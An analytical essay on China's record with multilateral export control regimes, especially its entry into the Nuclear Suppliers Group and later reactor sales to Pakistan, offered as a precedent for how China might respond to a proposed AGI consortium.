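# Why China Joined Some Export Control Clubs and Not Others, and What That Suggests for an AGI Consortium

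## The export control clubs and China's place in them

Since the 1970s, groups of mostly Western states have agreed to restrict exports of certain sensitive goods and technologies, such as reactor components, rocket engines, precursors for chemical weapons, and the machines that print advanced chips. These groups are called supplier regimes or, less formally, export control clubs. Five operate today, and China was once a target of their controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and much advanced technology, descends from CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War. People in China still see Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a South China Morning Post report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

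Yet China has spent much of the past three decades moving towards these groups. It formally applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004 and began membership talks with the Missile Technology Control Regime on 10 February, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China within months, but its bid to join the missile regime failed. When China wrote its own export rules, it also drew on the regimes' lists, including those of groups it has never joined. It is not obvious why a state would want to join clubs that had treated it as a risk, or why it would borrow their rules without being admitted.

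### How a supplier regime works

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common guidelines and lists for controlling sensitive exports. Each state applies them through its own law. None of the five regimes is based on a treaty. The nuclear and missile groups have no formal secretariat. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the nuclear group's paperwork, and the French government handles the missile group's.

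The members first agree on guidelines, which are the conditions a supplier attaches to a sale. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the buyer's government must give a formal assurance that the purchase is for peaceful use, promise not to pass it on without the seller's consent, and protect it physically. A buyer state without nuclear weapons must also accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear material and facilities, not only the item it is buying. The group added that last condition in 1992, according to the U.S. Department of State's fact sheet *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004).

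The control list sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Some entries have only one purpose, such as equipment for enriching uranium. Others are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses and are harder to agree on. Before the nuclear group adds one, its members ask whether would-be bomb makers have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would help. No list can cover everything, so the nuclear, missile and chemical groups all adopted "catch-all" rules between 2002 and 2004. These rules require governments to be able to stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapons programme.

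A company that wants to export a listed item then applies to its own government for a licence. The group neither approves nor refuses the sale, and other members can lobby that government but cannot overrule it. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool for making the most advanced chips, from the Dutch firm ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch government decided whether to license the export. According to The Star, the United States reportedly had to campaign for a refusal.

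When a member government refuses an export licence, it tells the other members so that the buyer cannot simply try another supplier. The clubs differ in how much a refusal binds other members. Under the missile regime's "no-undercut" rule, a member must consult any member that has refused to sell an item before selling it. The nuclear group has a similar practice for dual-use items, and the chemical and biological group adopted a no-undercut pledge in 2002, according to *The Australia Group at a Glance* from the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. Wassenaar members report certain refusals, but the association notes that they have no obligation to refuse what others have refused.

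The group makes all its collective decisions, from adding a list entry to admitting a member, by consensus, so a single objection can block any of them. According to the State Department's fact sheet, one delegation, which the department did not name, blocked compromise wording in March 2004 on the exemptions to the nuclear group's full-scope safeguards condition.

The consensus rule matters most at admission. Candidates are judged against published criteria, some of them strict. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports, allows no exceptions to its criteria (Australia Group, *Membership*). But a candidate that meets every criterion still needs the agreement of every existing member. Once admitted, it holds the same veto over every later change, so the existing members have the most leverage just before admission. They have little means of holding a member to its commitments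 afterwards. The missile regime (MTCR), for example, has no compliance or verification provisions.

Membership gives a state less access to goods than one might expect. The missile regime's guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and outsiders, and its members have stated explicitly that joining does not entitle a state to anyone's technology. Members get a say in the rules, shared information about suspicious buyers and refused sales, and whatever standing comes with being one of the states that set the standard.

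### The five regimes

The Zangger Committee is the oldest of the clubs. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to fill a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty obliges its parties to require safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but does not define the phrase. The group defined it with a list of items, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*. This is called a "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The committee now has 39 members, including every nuclear-weapon state the treaty recognises.

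The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1974 or 1975, depending on the account, after India exploded a nuclear device made with technology sold for peaceful purposes. The group adopted the Zangger list, added stricter conditions, and brought in major suppliers outside the NPT. It published its first guidelines in 1978, then did not meet regularly again until 1991. By then it was clear that an NPT member had run a secret weapons programme by buying dual-use goods that the list did not cover. The group added a second list for such goods in 1992. It has 48 participating governments.

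The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. It started in 1985 with fifteen members, and Australia chairs it permanently. The discovery later that decade that Western firms had helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya led to much stronger controls, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025). All its participants belong to the treaties banning both kinds of weapon. The Australia Group (2026) counted 42 countries and the European Union as participants at its June 2026 plenary.

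The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended the aim to chemical and biological warheads. Its central controls cover complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should refuse to export these on all but rare occasions, and they may never export the factories that make them. The regime grew from 7 members to 35, but SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a stalemate over new admissions since the early 2000s. Only Bulgaria (2004) and India (2016) joined after 2001, according to the regime's own list.

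The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest scope. One of its lists covers conventional weapons, and the other covers dual-use technology in nine areas, including special materials, computers, sensors and propulsion. Thirty-three states, including Russia, founded it in 1996 to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and of technology with military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states. The lists are deliberately public. In *General Debate Statement*, the head of the secretariat, Molnár (2026), called them "a public good" open to any interested country, member or not.

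### Where China stands

China first took part in a multilateral export control regime in October 1997, when it joined the Zangger Committee, according to Anthony and Zanders in *Multilateral security-related export controls*. It joined the NSG in 2004. The best evidence on the other three groups comes from the Chinese government's own publications, especially the white paper in China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021), which lists the rounds of talks held with each.

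| Regime | Members today | China's status | Contact so far | Use of the regime's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 39 | Member since 1997 | Full participation | China reports covering all items |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Member since 2004 | Full participation | China reports covering all items |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | Applicant since 2004, not admitted; adherent in practice | Five rounds of dialogue | Consulted in drafting China's own missile list |
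| Australia Group | 42 and the EU | In dialogue | Six rounds of consultation | China describes its controls as "basically in line" |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | In dialogue; reportedly never applied | Five rounds of dialogue, the last in 2008 | Source of some Chinese entries, such as drones |

The last column relies on China's own statements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) claims complete coverage of the two nuclear lists. The ministry's *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010) is the source of the phrase "basically in line", which it applies to China's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile controls together. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether China's lists match, but it is much harder to see whether officials enforce them.

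The Wassenaar and MTCR entries need caveats. The claim that China never applied to Wassenaar comes from one unnamed diplomatic source in Vienna, quoted in The Star, though it fits the Chinese documents, which mention talks but no application. The status of China's MTCR application is less clear. The 2021 white paper still presents China as an applicant. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), the passage on the regimes no longer mentions the application and lists the MTCR with the Australia Group and Wassenaar as bodies with which China "maintained contact". The ministry's November 2025 white paper uses nearly the same words. Neither text mentions a withdrawal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, still listed the application as "under review" on its page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which it stopped updating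 in April 2026.

India's memberships are the reverse of China's. India joined the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, but it is not in the NSG, the most important of the groups that China joined.

### What an outsider can do

A state outside one of these clubs has four broad options. It can join, which requires accepting the rules and getting every member's consent. It can adhere, which means following the club's guidelines and control list without being a member. It can ignore the club and export as it likes. Or it can found a counter-club, a rival group that serves the same purpose.

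Adherence can be formal or informal. The missile regime has had an official procedure for it since 2014, and MTCR's *Membership* lists four recognised adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. China has agreed to apply the guidelines but is not on the list, so its adherence is declared but not recognised. Adherence seems a bad deal for the adherent, which accepts the restraint but gets no vote, and the missile regime has no observer category either. It is a good deal for members, which lose less by giving up a sale if outsiders give it up too. The diplomatic source in The Star described Wassenaar's interest in strong controls by non-members, including China, as a matter of a "level playing field".

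A state can choose a different option in each field. China has joined clubs that control nuclear exports and has adhered to the missile club's rules without joining it, and it could change either choice.

### Withholding and building

All five groups are restraint regimes, meaning that their members agree to withhold something from others, such as missile parts. Members of a capability-pooling project instead build something together, such as a space station, and share the result.

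The distinction matters for a more recent proposal, an AGI consortium, in which several states, usually the United States and its allies, would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. Its designers would have to decide whether to admit China, and guess whether China, if kept out, would ask to join, follow the consortium's rules from outside, carry on alone, or organise a rival. The supplier regimes come up in that debate because they are among the few Western-led technology clubs to which China's response is on record. They are an imperfect precedent because a consortium would pool a capability among its members, as a space station does, and very probably withhold it from everyone else, as an export control club does. Membership would also be worth far more than a seat at a supplier regime's annual plenary.

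For that reason the details of each case count for more than the bare tally of clubs joined and not joined. Six questions make the cases comparable:

- What did the group control or build? Giving up reactor sales to a few customers is a different sacrifice from giving up a missile trade.
- Was China itself a target of the group, or was the group worried about third countries?
- What did entry cost, in sales forgone, laws rewritten and inspections accepted?
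- What did entry give that China could not get from outside? Where the lists are public and membership carries no right to technology, the answer may be little beyond status and a veto.
- Who could refuse? Under the consensus rule any single member can, which makes it hard to tell a candidate that failed the criteria from one that a rival did not want.
- What did China do next, whether it got in or not?

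## How China came to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In the early 1980s, Chinese firms exported nuclear materials without asking the buyers to accept international inspection. Argentina bought uranium concentrate, low-enriched uranium and heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Brazil bought about 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. South Africa, which was building nuclear weapons, received enriched uranium and 60 tonnes of heavy water. Even India, China's rival, received at least 130 tonnes of heavy water between 1982 and 1987. These figures come from *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a study of two decades of US-Chinese bargaining over such exports.

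Medeiros attributes most of this trade to money. The Chinese government was cutting its support for the nuclear industry and telling it to move from military to civilian work, and exports earned foreign currency. Firms negotiated their own deals, often through middlemen, and the central government vetted few if any of them.

China helped Pakistan's weapons programme directly, for strategic rather than commercial reasons, because a nuclear-armed Pakistan would balance India. A classified State Department assessment of June 1983 concluded that China had assisted Pakistan's effort to develop nuclear weapons. Other US intelligence indicated that China had probably handed over a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. China could give up its commercial sales fairly easily if offered something better, but its tie to Pakistan was much harder to bargain away and shaped every later step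 towards the NSG.

### The 1985 agreement

China also wanted to buy reactors. It planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, and most reactor designs on the world market derived from American ones. But US law barred American companies from exporting reactors to China until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks on an agreement began in 1981, but Washington suspended them the next year over China's exports. When they resumed in 1983, US negotiators said in every round that an agreement depended on shared nonproliferation principles.

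China moved quickly to put its commercial nuclear trade under safeguards. It joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and promised to require the agency's safeguards on all its nuclear exports. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in Washington that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. In late 1984 and early 1985 China signed agreements with Brazil and Argentina that put everything it supplied to them under safeguards. By Medeiros's dates, however, the heavy water sales to India may have continued until 1987.

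China conceded much less on Pakistan. Shortly after President Reagan watched officials initial the agreement in Beijing in April 1984, reports emerged that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Washington asked for firmer promises. Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador for nonproliferation, eventually wrote down what he understood China to have promised and presented the paper in Beijing. The Chinese officials refused to sign it, but by Kennedy's account they agreed to it orally. The Reagan administration decided this was enough, and the two governments signed the agreement on 23 July 1985.

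The agreement's inspection terms were weak. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) quotes a memorandum to Reagan in which Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, reported that the Chinese had "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American supplies. The two sides settled for visits and exchanges of information, and left the details for later. Adelman still recommended the agreement. He worried about the "maverick" supplier, a state outside the controls that could sell what everyone else had agreed to withhold. That is an argument for bringing such a state in, and US officials were still making a version of it in 2004.

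Congress let the agreement enter into force on 30 December 1985, but barred exports under it until the president certified that the arrangements with China would effectively ensure peaceful use. He also had to certify that China had supplied further information about its nonproliferation policies, and that nothing in that information triggered the American ban on nuclear exports to countries that help others to proliferate. Finally, he had to certify that the United States remained free to refuse China permission to reprocess American fuel. Congress would then have 30 days of continuous session to review the decision.

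Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush issued the required certifications. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress passed a law suspending nuclear cooperation and requiring a further certification. When President Clinton certified the agreement in 1998, he told Congress that it had gone unused because the United States had continuing questions about contacts between Chinese entities and Pakistan's weapons programme. For twelve years, the United States had withheld nuclear cooperation that China wanted, mainly because of Pakistan.

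### Why China chose the Zangger Committee first

China joined the NPT in March 1992, and by 1994 US officials thought it was taking nonproliferation more seriously. They suggested that the 1985 agreement might come into use after all if China took certain steps. John Wolf, later the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, described those steps in testimony published as *State Dept. Recommends Broader Nonproliferation Role for China* (2004). When serious negotiations began in the spring of 1995, Washington asked China to join one of the two multilateral nuclear export groups, the NSG or the Zangger Committee.

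The two groups' lists of nuclear equipment were much the same, but only the NSG required buyers to accept inspection of their whole nuclear programme, known as full-scope safeguards. A Zangger member had to ensure inspection only of the item it sold and the nuclear material used with it. China was then supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma. Pakistan was willing to put that reactor under inspection but not the rest of its programme, which included its weapons facilities. The NSG's rule would have hindered this trade and the Zangger Committee's would not, and China chose to join the Zangger Committee.

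This explanation comes from Wolf, who called the reason "obvious" and cited no Chinese statement of it. But Chinese diplomats later kept asking how the NSG treated existing contracts, which fits his explanation.

In early 1996, before China joined either group, news reports disclosed that a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold Pakistan's Kahuta laboratory 5,000 ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The magnets were not on any international control list, though a larger component that contains them was. The scandal exposed gaps in China's controls, as the country had no public regulations covering nuclear exports of any kind. Foreign Ministry officials said privately that they had not known of the sale, according to Medeiros.

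US law provided for heavy penalties, including the loss of some $10 billion in loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. In May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, citing a new Chinese promise not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The affair gave Washington a concrete reason to want written Chinese rules on dual-use goods, since another Foreign Ministry pledge would not stop a firm from making deals the ministry never saw.

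China issued its first public nuclear export regulations in September 1997. Wolf described their control list as substantively identical to the NSG's trigger list. The Americans also wanted dual-use rules in time for President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington that October. The Chinese negotiators replied that drawing up a dual-use list was complicated and getting their ministries to approve it would be even harder. Dick Stratford, a member of the US team, asked why they needed to write their own when the NSG already had one, which the IAEA had translated into Chinese. They answered that they could not slavishly copy what others had done. The entries in the list China published the following spring matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

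Wolf's anecdote shows how a state can adopt most of a club's rules before it joins. By mid-1998 China had put both of the NSG's lists into its own regulations. The main rule it had not accepted was the full-scope safeguards condition, the only one that would have required it to give up a customer.

China took the other steps just before the summit. On 16 October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, and it promised in a confidential letter to the US secretary of state to begin no new nuclear projects in Iran. On 29 October Clinton announced that he would activate the 1985 agreement. American reactor builders had lobbied hard for this, hoping to sell to a Chinese market worth up to $50 billion. Sixty-two members of Congress had urged Clinton in a July letter not to certify, and sceptics objected that China had still not joined the NSG. Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998,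 and Congress did not pass a law to stop him before its review ended on 18 March.

China had therefore obtained its main material reward, legal access to American reactors, six years before it applied to the NSG.

### From outreach to admission

The NSG included China in its outreach programme from 1997 and briefed it each year on the group's work. In early 2002, when Wolf chaired the group, his briefing paper stated that China had informally suggested it might be interested in membership. According to the outreach report to that May's plenary, China had asked about the grandfather clause, which lets a new member complete contracts made before it joined. Wolf called this "a clear signal" that China was thinking about joining. The 2003 plenary, in Busan, agreed by consensus to pursue Chinese membership over the coming year. That autumn, Chinese officials in Vienna asked again how the clause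 worked.

Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing were resolving a problem left over from the 1985 agreement. By April 2000, the US Department of Energy had held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology to China because the two governments could not agree on how China would promise not to pass it on. Washington wanted a blanket assurance, while China offered to give assurances case by case. They agreed on a procedure in September 2003. In December, China published a white paper on its nonproliferation policy and export controls.

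China applied on 26 January 2004 and informed the IAEA the same day. In its letter of application, it promised to follow the group's guidelines and control lists. It also said it would make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply under national law, or by government decree if the legislation took too long. In its letter to the IAEA, however, China said it would, "once admitted into NSG, act in accordance with the NSG Guidelines". It had copied the control lists before joining, but it offered to follow the full guidelines only in return for admission.

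On 22 March the group's chairman told the members he thought China had taken all the steps needed for them to consider admitting it. He asked for written replies by 30 April. By 17 May, 30 of the 40 members had answered. Nine were in favour: South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Turkey, Russia and the United States.

The other 21 were European Union countries, which hesitated mainly because of three other applicants. Estonia, Lithuania and Malta had all joined the EU on 1 May and had also applied to the NSG, and Wolf said Russia "has not been positive" about the two Baltic states. The EU members therefore told the chairman that they wanted to discuss all four applications together at the plenary. Because the NSG decides by consensus, Russia's reluctance over Estonia and Lithuania could then delay China, which Russia supported. The chairman proposed inviting all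 four applicants to the plenary as observers and settling the matter there.

Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that the plenary met in Sweden at the end of May and admitted China. The group had 40 members before the meeting and Lucas gives 44 afterwards, so the other three applicants evidently got in too. China joined four months after it applied and nine years after the United States first suggested it.

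### The argument in Congress

Ten days before the admission, the International Relations Committee of the US House of Representatives questioned Wolf about it at a hearing titled *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). The United States could have blocked China by objecting, and the members wanted to know why it had not asked more of China.

Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman, called China "one of the principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology and asked whether it might hinder the NSG's work from inside. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, asked whether China would help toughen the rules or stall them. Wolf answered that China had not been a "spoiler" during its seven years in the Zangger Committee. He added that the positions in China's white paper were close to those of most members, for instance on catch-all controls, and that Chinese officials had commented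 favourably on President Bush's recent proposals. This was fair evidence of how China behaved in a small technical committee, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in the NSG, since China had chosen the Zangger Committee precisely because membership would not interfere with its sales to Pakistan.

Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, pointed out that Russia belonged to the NSG and still had a poor export record. He asked what the group could do to a member that broke its commitments. Wolf conceded that these were political commitments, which members interpreted differently. He thought membership would still help, because several dozen governments could then press China, where only Washington had done so before. He did not expect China to behave like Russia, which he thought was protecting its nuclear trade with India. He said in his prepared statement that China had no comparable supply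 relationship to defend. But China clearly had one with Pakistan, where it went on to build more reactors after joining the NSG.

Wolf said that China had largely ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran. He said two older projects, exempted under the 1997 understanding, were winding down slowly. One was a mine, and he could not remember the other. He saw no clear sign of further activity but would not go into detail in public.

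The members also asked about Chinese firms that the United States had sanctioned, some only the month before. Lantos doubted that Beijing controlled its own companies and said he had seen little evidence that it punished offenders. Wolf agreed that enforcement was poor and that the company "in the street" did not yet believe it had to stop. But most of the sanctions cases concerned missiles and chemicals. He said the United States had not seen the kind of nuclear activity that had worried it some years earlier, though he allowed that it might have missed such activity.

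In the sharpest exchange, Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, argued that the United States should get something in return for granting what China wanted, such as Chinese pressure on Pakistan to tighten its export controls. Wolf replied that Ackerman was overestimating how much leverage NSG membership provided. The United States had tied nuclear rewards to nuclear behaviour for a decade. Wolf said that adding demands about missiles, chemicals and Pakistan's conduct at the last moment would bring no progress on those issues and could lose China's cooperation on nuclear exports. When Smith asked whether the group would probably have accepted China if the United States had stayed neutral, Wolf said he believed so.

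Ackerman was right that the United States was about to lose its leverage, since China would have a veto once it joined the group. Washington had told China that it expected support for two of Bush's proposals, a ban on new transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and a requirement that buyers accept a stricter inspection agreement known as the Additional Protocol. But it had not made its vote on China's admission conditional on either. Wolf's argument depends on a prediction of how China would have reacted, which nobody tested. The earlier record does support him, because the demands that China met in 1997 were narrow, limited to nuclear issues and tied to a reward it had wanted for years.

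### Chashma II and the price of entry

The contract for a second reactor at Chashma troubled the committee most. China had announced the project less than three weeks before the plenary. Pakistan still refused full-scope safeguards, so an NSG member could not have made a new agreement of this kind. Because China signed before it joined, the grandfather clause covered the sale.

Wolf said that the United States would have preferred no such cooperation but had known of the plan for some time. He added that the IAEA would inspect the reactor and that the group had always let new members finish existing contracts. China had also said it would tell the group the details of the deal, though the guidelines did not yet require this. When Ackerman asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract, Wolf said he had not and was not aware that anyone had asked for it. The State Department had asked for "full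 information" about the deals that China wanted to exempt, and as far as he knew, China had not yet replied.

Lantos thought the exemption might be tolerable, but he warned that China could later present further projects in Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted the exact scope of the deal in writing before China was admitted. The hearing contains no sign that Washington had obtained this.

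China gave up little by joining the NSG in 2004. It had belonged to the NPT for twelve years, already required IAEA safeguards on its exports, and had used the NSG's lists for six years. According to Medeiros, it had few remaining nuclear exports. The main new thing it gave up was the freedom to make nuclear deals with states that rejected full-scope safeguards, above all Pakistan. The grandfather clause let it supply Pakistan with one more reactor before that restriction applied.

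What China gained is harder to establish. When Ackerman asked what China got out of joining, Wolf said it would become part of the main rule-setting body for the nuclear trade, which suited a permanent member of the UN Security Council. When pressed, he said one would have to ask China. China had been the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the group, so it could gain some status by joining, along with a vote on future rules.

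Access to reactors probably mattered less at this stage than it had in 1997. China planned to build 24 to 30 new reactors by 2020. The American firm Westinghouse bid for four of them in February 2005 and signed a contract in July 2007. But the 1985 agreement, in use since 1998, already allowed American reactor sales, and French companies had been supplying China for years. The NSG's full-scope safeguards rule did not apply to China as a buyer, because China was a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Wolf denied that the hope of selling reactors had influenced American support. He had a clear motive to deny it, but the sequence of events supports his account. The 1985 agreement was due to expire on 30 December 2015. In April 2015, President Obama sent Congress a 30-year replacement (Holt, Nikitin and Kerr, 2015, *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*), and Congress did not block it.

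The history of the two Chashma reactors suggests that China was willing to make moderate concessions to join the NSG, but not to give up a sale it had already arranged with Pakistan. It chose not to join in 1995, while it was supplying the first reactor. It asked about existing contracts in 2002 and 2003, and joined once it had signed the second contract. The timing could be partly coincidental, since reactor deals take years to negotiate, but China's repeated questions make that hard to believe.

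The same facts also support a more favourable reading. A government that meant to ignore the full-scope safeguards rule would have had little need to sign the reactor contract before joining. China's decision to do so suggests it expected the rule to constrain it after May 2004, or at least expected to need a legal argument for any sale that broke it. The existing members were prepared to accept one more reactor in Pakistan to have China inside the group.

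## What China did as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The full-scope safeguards rule should have ended China's reactor sales to Pakistan after Chashma II, which China had contracted to build just before joining, but China supplied at least four more reactors. In the group's other long dispute, over India, China let the members relax the same rule for India in 2008 but has resisted India's membership since 2016. In routine business, China has behaved much as American officials predicted in 2004, when they told Congress that it would not be a "spoiler".

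### Four more reactors for Pakistan

Pakistani officials had hinted at a third and fourth reactor at Chashma for some time before any sign of Chinese confirmation appeared. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, describes finding such a sign by chance in March 2010, at an industry exhibition in Beijing. A subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation had listed the two reactors on a panel showing its construction projects through 2015. Each reactor would produce about 300 megawatts, and China and Pakistan did not intend to ask the NSG for a waiver, according to World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*.

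China relied on the grandfather clause. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the expansion was part of an agreement China and Pakistan had made in 2003, the year before China joined. On this view, the clause covers whatever the earlier agreement provided for, even if the two sides settled the details later. They seem to have done so, since IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, dates the general agreement on the third and fourth units to 2009.

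The objection was that China had already told the group what the clause would cover. Hibbs writes that, according to people present in 2004, China said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma I and II, and listed the goods it still had to deliver under the old agreement. If so, the exemption covered only what was on that list, which did not include the new reactors. In June 2010, US State Department spokesman Noel Clay said in The Washington Times (2010) that the new reactors appeared to go beyond what the members had exempted, in which case they would need a specific exception approved by consensus.

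The objection seems stronger. If a framework agreement could cover any later reactor, the rule would not restrict China's reactor sales to Pakistan at all, and China would have had no reason to give the members a list. But the evidence for the list comes from unnamed participants in a closed meeting. Tom Lantos had also asked for a clear written undertaking at the 2004 hearing, and a government that held one would probably have used firmer words than Clay's "appears to extend beyond".

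Ten members asked China to explain the deal at the group's plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 2010. China replied that its current and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments to the NPT and the NSG. According to Hibbs, many of those present took this as a hint that China considered the reactors exempt. That September, China indicated that it might see no need for the group's approval, according to *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Western members pressed China again at the 2011 plenary, but diplomats who attended saw no sign that it would reconsider, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A couple of months before that plenary, Pakistani officials had told Hibbs that work on the foundations of Chashma III was beginning.

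The other members could not stop the sale. The guidelines are voluntary, as the chair reminded an NPT conference in the group's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026). Decisions also require consensus, so any other member could have refused an exception if China had asked for one. But China claimed that it needed no exception, so the group could rule against it only by reaching a consensus that China was wrong, which required China's own agreement. IDSA reports that the group never agreed on whether the clause applied. The American Foreign Policy Council, a US think tank, argues that Beijing avoided the group because the members might have refused a waiver for Pakistan, and a sale after that would have been a blatant violation.

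Critics also had little basis for objecting under the NPT, so China broke at most a political commitment. Article III.2 contains no explicit requirement about the buyer's other facilities (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* points out that international inspections cover the Chinese-built reactors in Pakistan, but only those plants.

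In February 2013 the heads of the China National Nuclear Corporation and Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission signed an initial agreement for a larger, 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*. The deal turned out to cover two reactors, on the coast near Karachi. A Pakistani official explained the secrecy by saying, "I fear dirty hands will start their spoiling work." China's foreign ministry would say only that it had "noted the relevant report", according to CLAWS, an Indian military think tank. The grandfather argument is harder to make for these reactors, because they were a bigger type and were not on the site China had been developing before 2004. The American Foreign Policy Council noted that specialists had hoped Chashma III and IV would be the only use of the loophole.

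A Chinese official confirmed in February 2015 that China had helped build six reactors in Pakistan, according to News Nation's *China continues to sell nuclear reactors to Pak*. That number matches the four reactors at Chashma and two near Karachi. Vajiram & Ravi's *About China-Pak Nuclear Deal*, a briefing from an Indian exam-coaching company, also describes a more recent reactor deal, but it is too weak a source to establish the deal's terms.

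### The exemption for India

The members who objected to these sales had weakened their own position in 2008, when they agreed, at the urging of the United States, to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule. India had never joined the NPT and kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list items for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, and dual-use goods for those facilities and for other peaceful purposes. The members based the decision on India's commitments and actions, and agreed to keep consulting one another about how it worked.

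Any member could have blocked the exemption for India, and several had resisted the idea since 2005. Hibbs writes that China "acquiesced" while telling the group that it favoured the change on the principle of "non-discrimination". China may not have wanted to be the state that defied Washington. But the principle was also useful to Pakistan, which was soon demanding the same trading rights as India. Hibbs writes that by 2010 China had joined the United States, Russia and France in preparing to export reactors to states outside the NPT.

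The two trades had similar inspection terms. In both India and Pakistan, the IAEA would inspect the civil plants but not the weapons programme. But India had made commitments and obtained a decision from the whole group, while Pakistan had no such decision and China did not ask for one.

Some Western specialists thought the exemption had damaged the group and that general criteria would remedy this. In *NSG Membership*, Goldschmidt (2011) wrote that the exemption undermined the credibility of the nonproliferation regime, and proposed common criteria for admitting states outside the NPT. A month later Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich, proposed criteria for trade with states that lacked full-scope safeguards. Their scheme would have given China and Pakistan a legitimate way to pursue their deals. Hibbs warned that without such criteria the group would drift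 into a "don't-ask-don't-tell policy". Five years later, China itself called for common criteria as a condition for considering India's membership.

### India's application and China's test

India applied to join on 10 May 2016 and Pakistan followed within days, according to the Indian news site The Wire. The exemption had already given India access to nuclear trade, but membership would also give it standing and a veto over Pakistan's admission. The plenary in Seoul that June took no decision on India and agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of participation by states outside the NPT, as reported in World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

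China first objected that India had not signed the NPT. By November it had developed this objection into what it called a two-step approach. The foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said in a briefing reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that members should first agree on a solution for all applicants outside the NPT, and only then consider individual applications. The solution had to be non-discriminatory and preserve the treaty's authority. China has denied that this amounts to a veto. In 2019 another spokesman said that "no member was blocking any country", because the plenary would not discuss any particular applicant until it had a general plan, according to Scroll.in (2019).

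India replied that France had joined the NSG without signing the NPT, and that treaty membership was irrelevant because the group was an export control body, not a nonproliferation one (The Express Tribune, *China says no room for India in NSG yet*). France's entry shows that signing the treaty was not always required. But the treaty recognises France as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so admitting it did not imply accepting a new one. India's second argument is weaker, since the NSG's chair describes the group's purpose as reinforcing Article III.2 of the NPT.

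The United States blamed China alone for India's failure to gain membership. In January 2017, days before the Obama administration left office, Nisha Desai Biswal, its assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, said there was "one outlier that needs to be addressed and that is China", the Indian newspaper Udayavani reported. China's spokeswoman answered that membership should not be a "farewell gift" for countries to give each other, according to NDTV.

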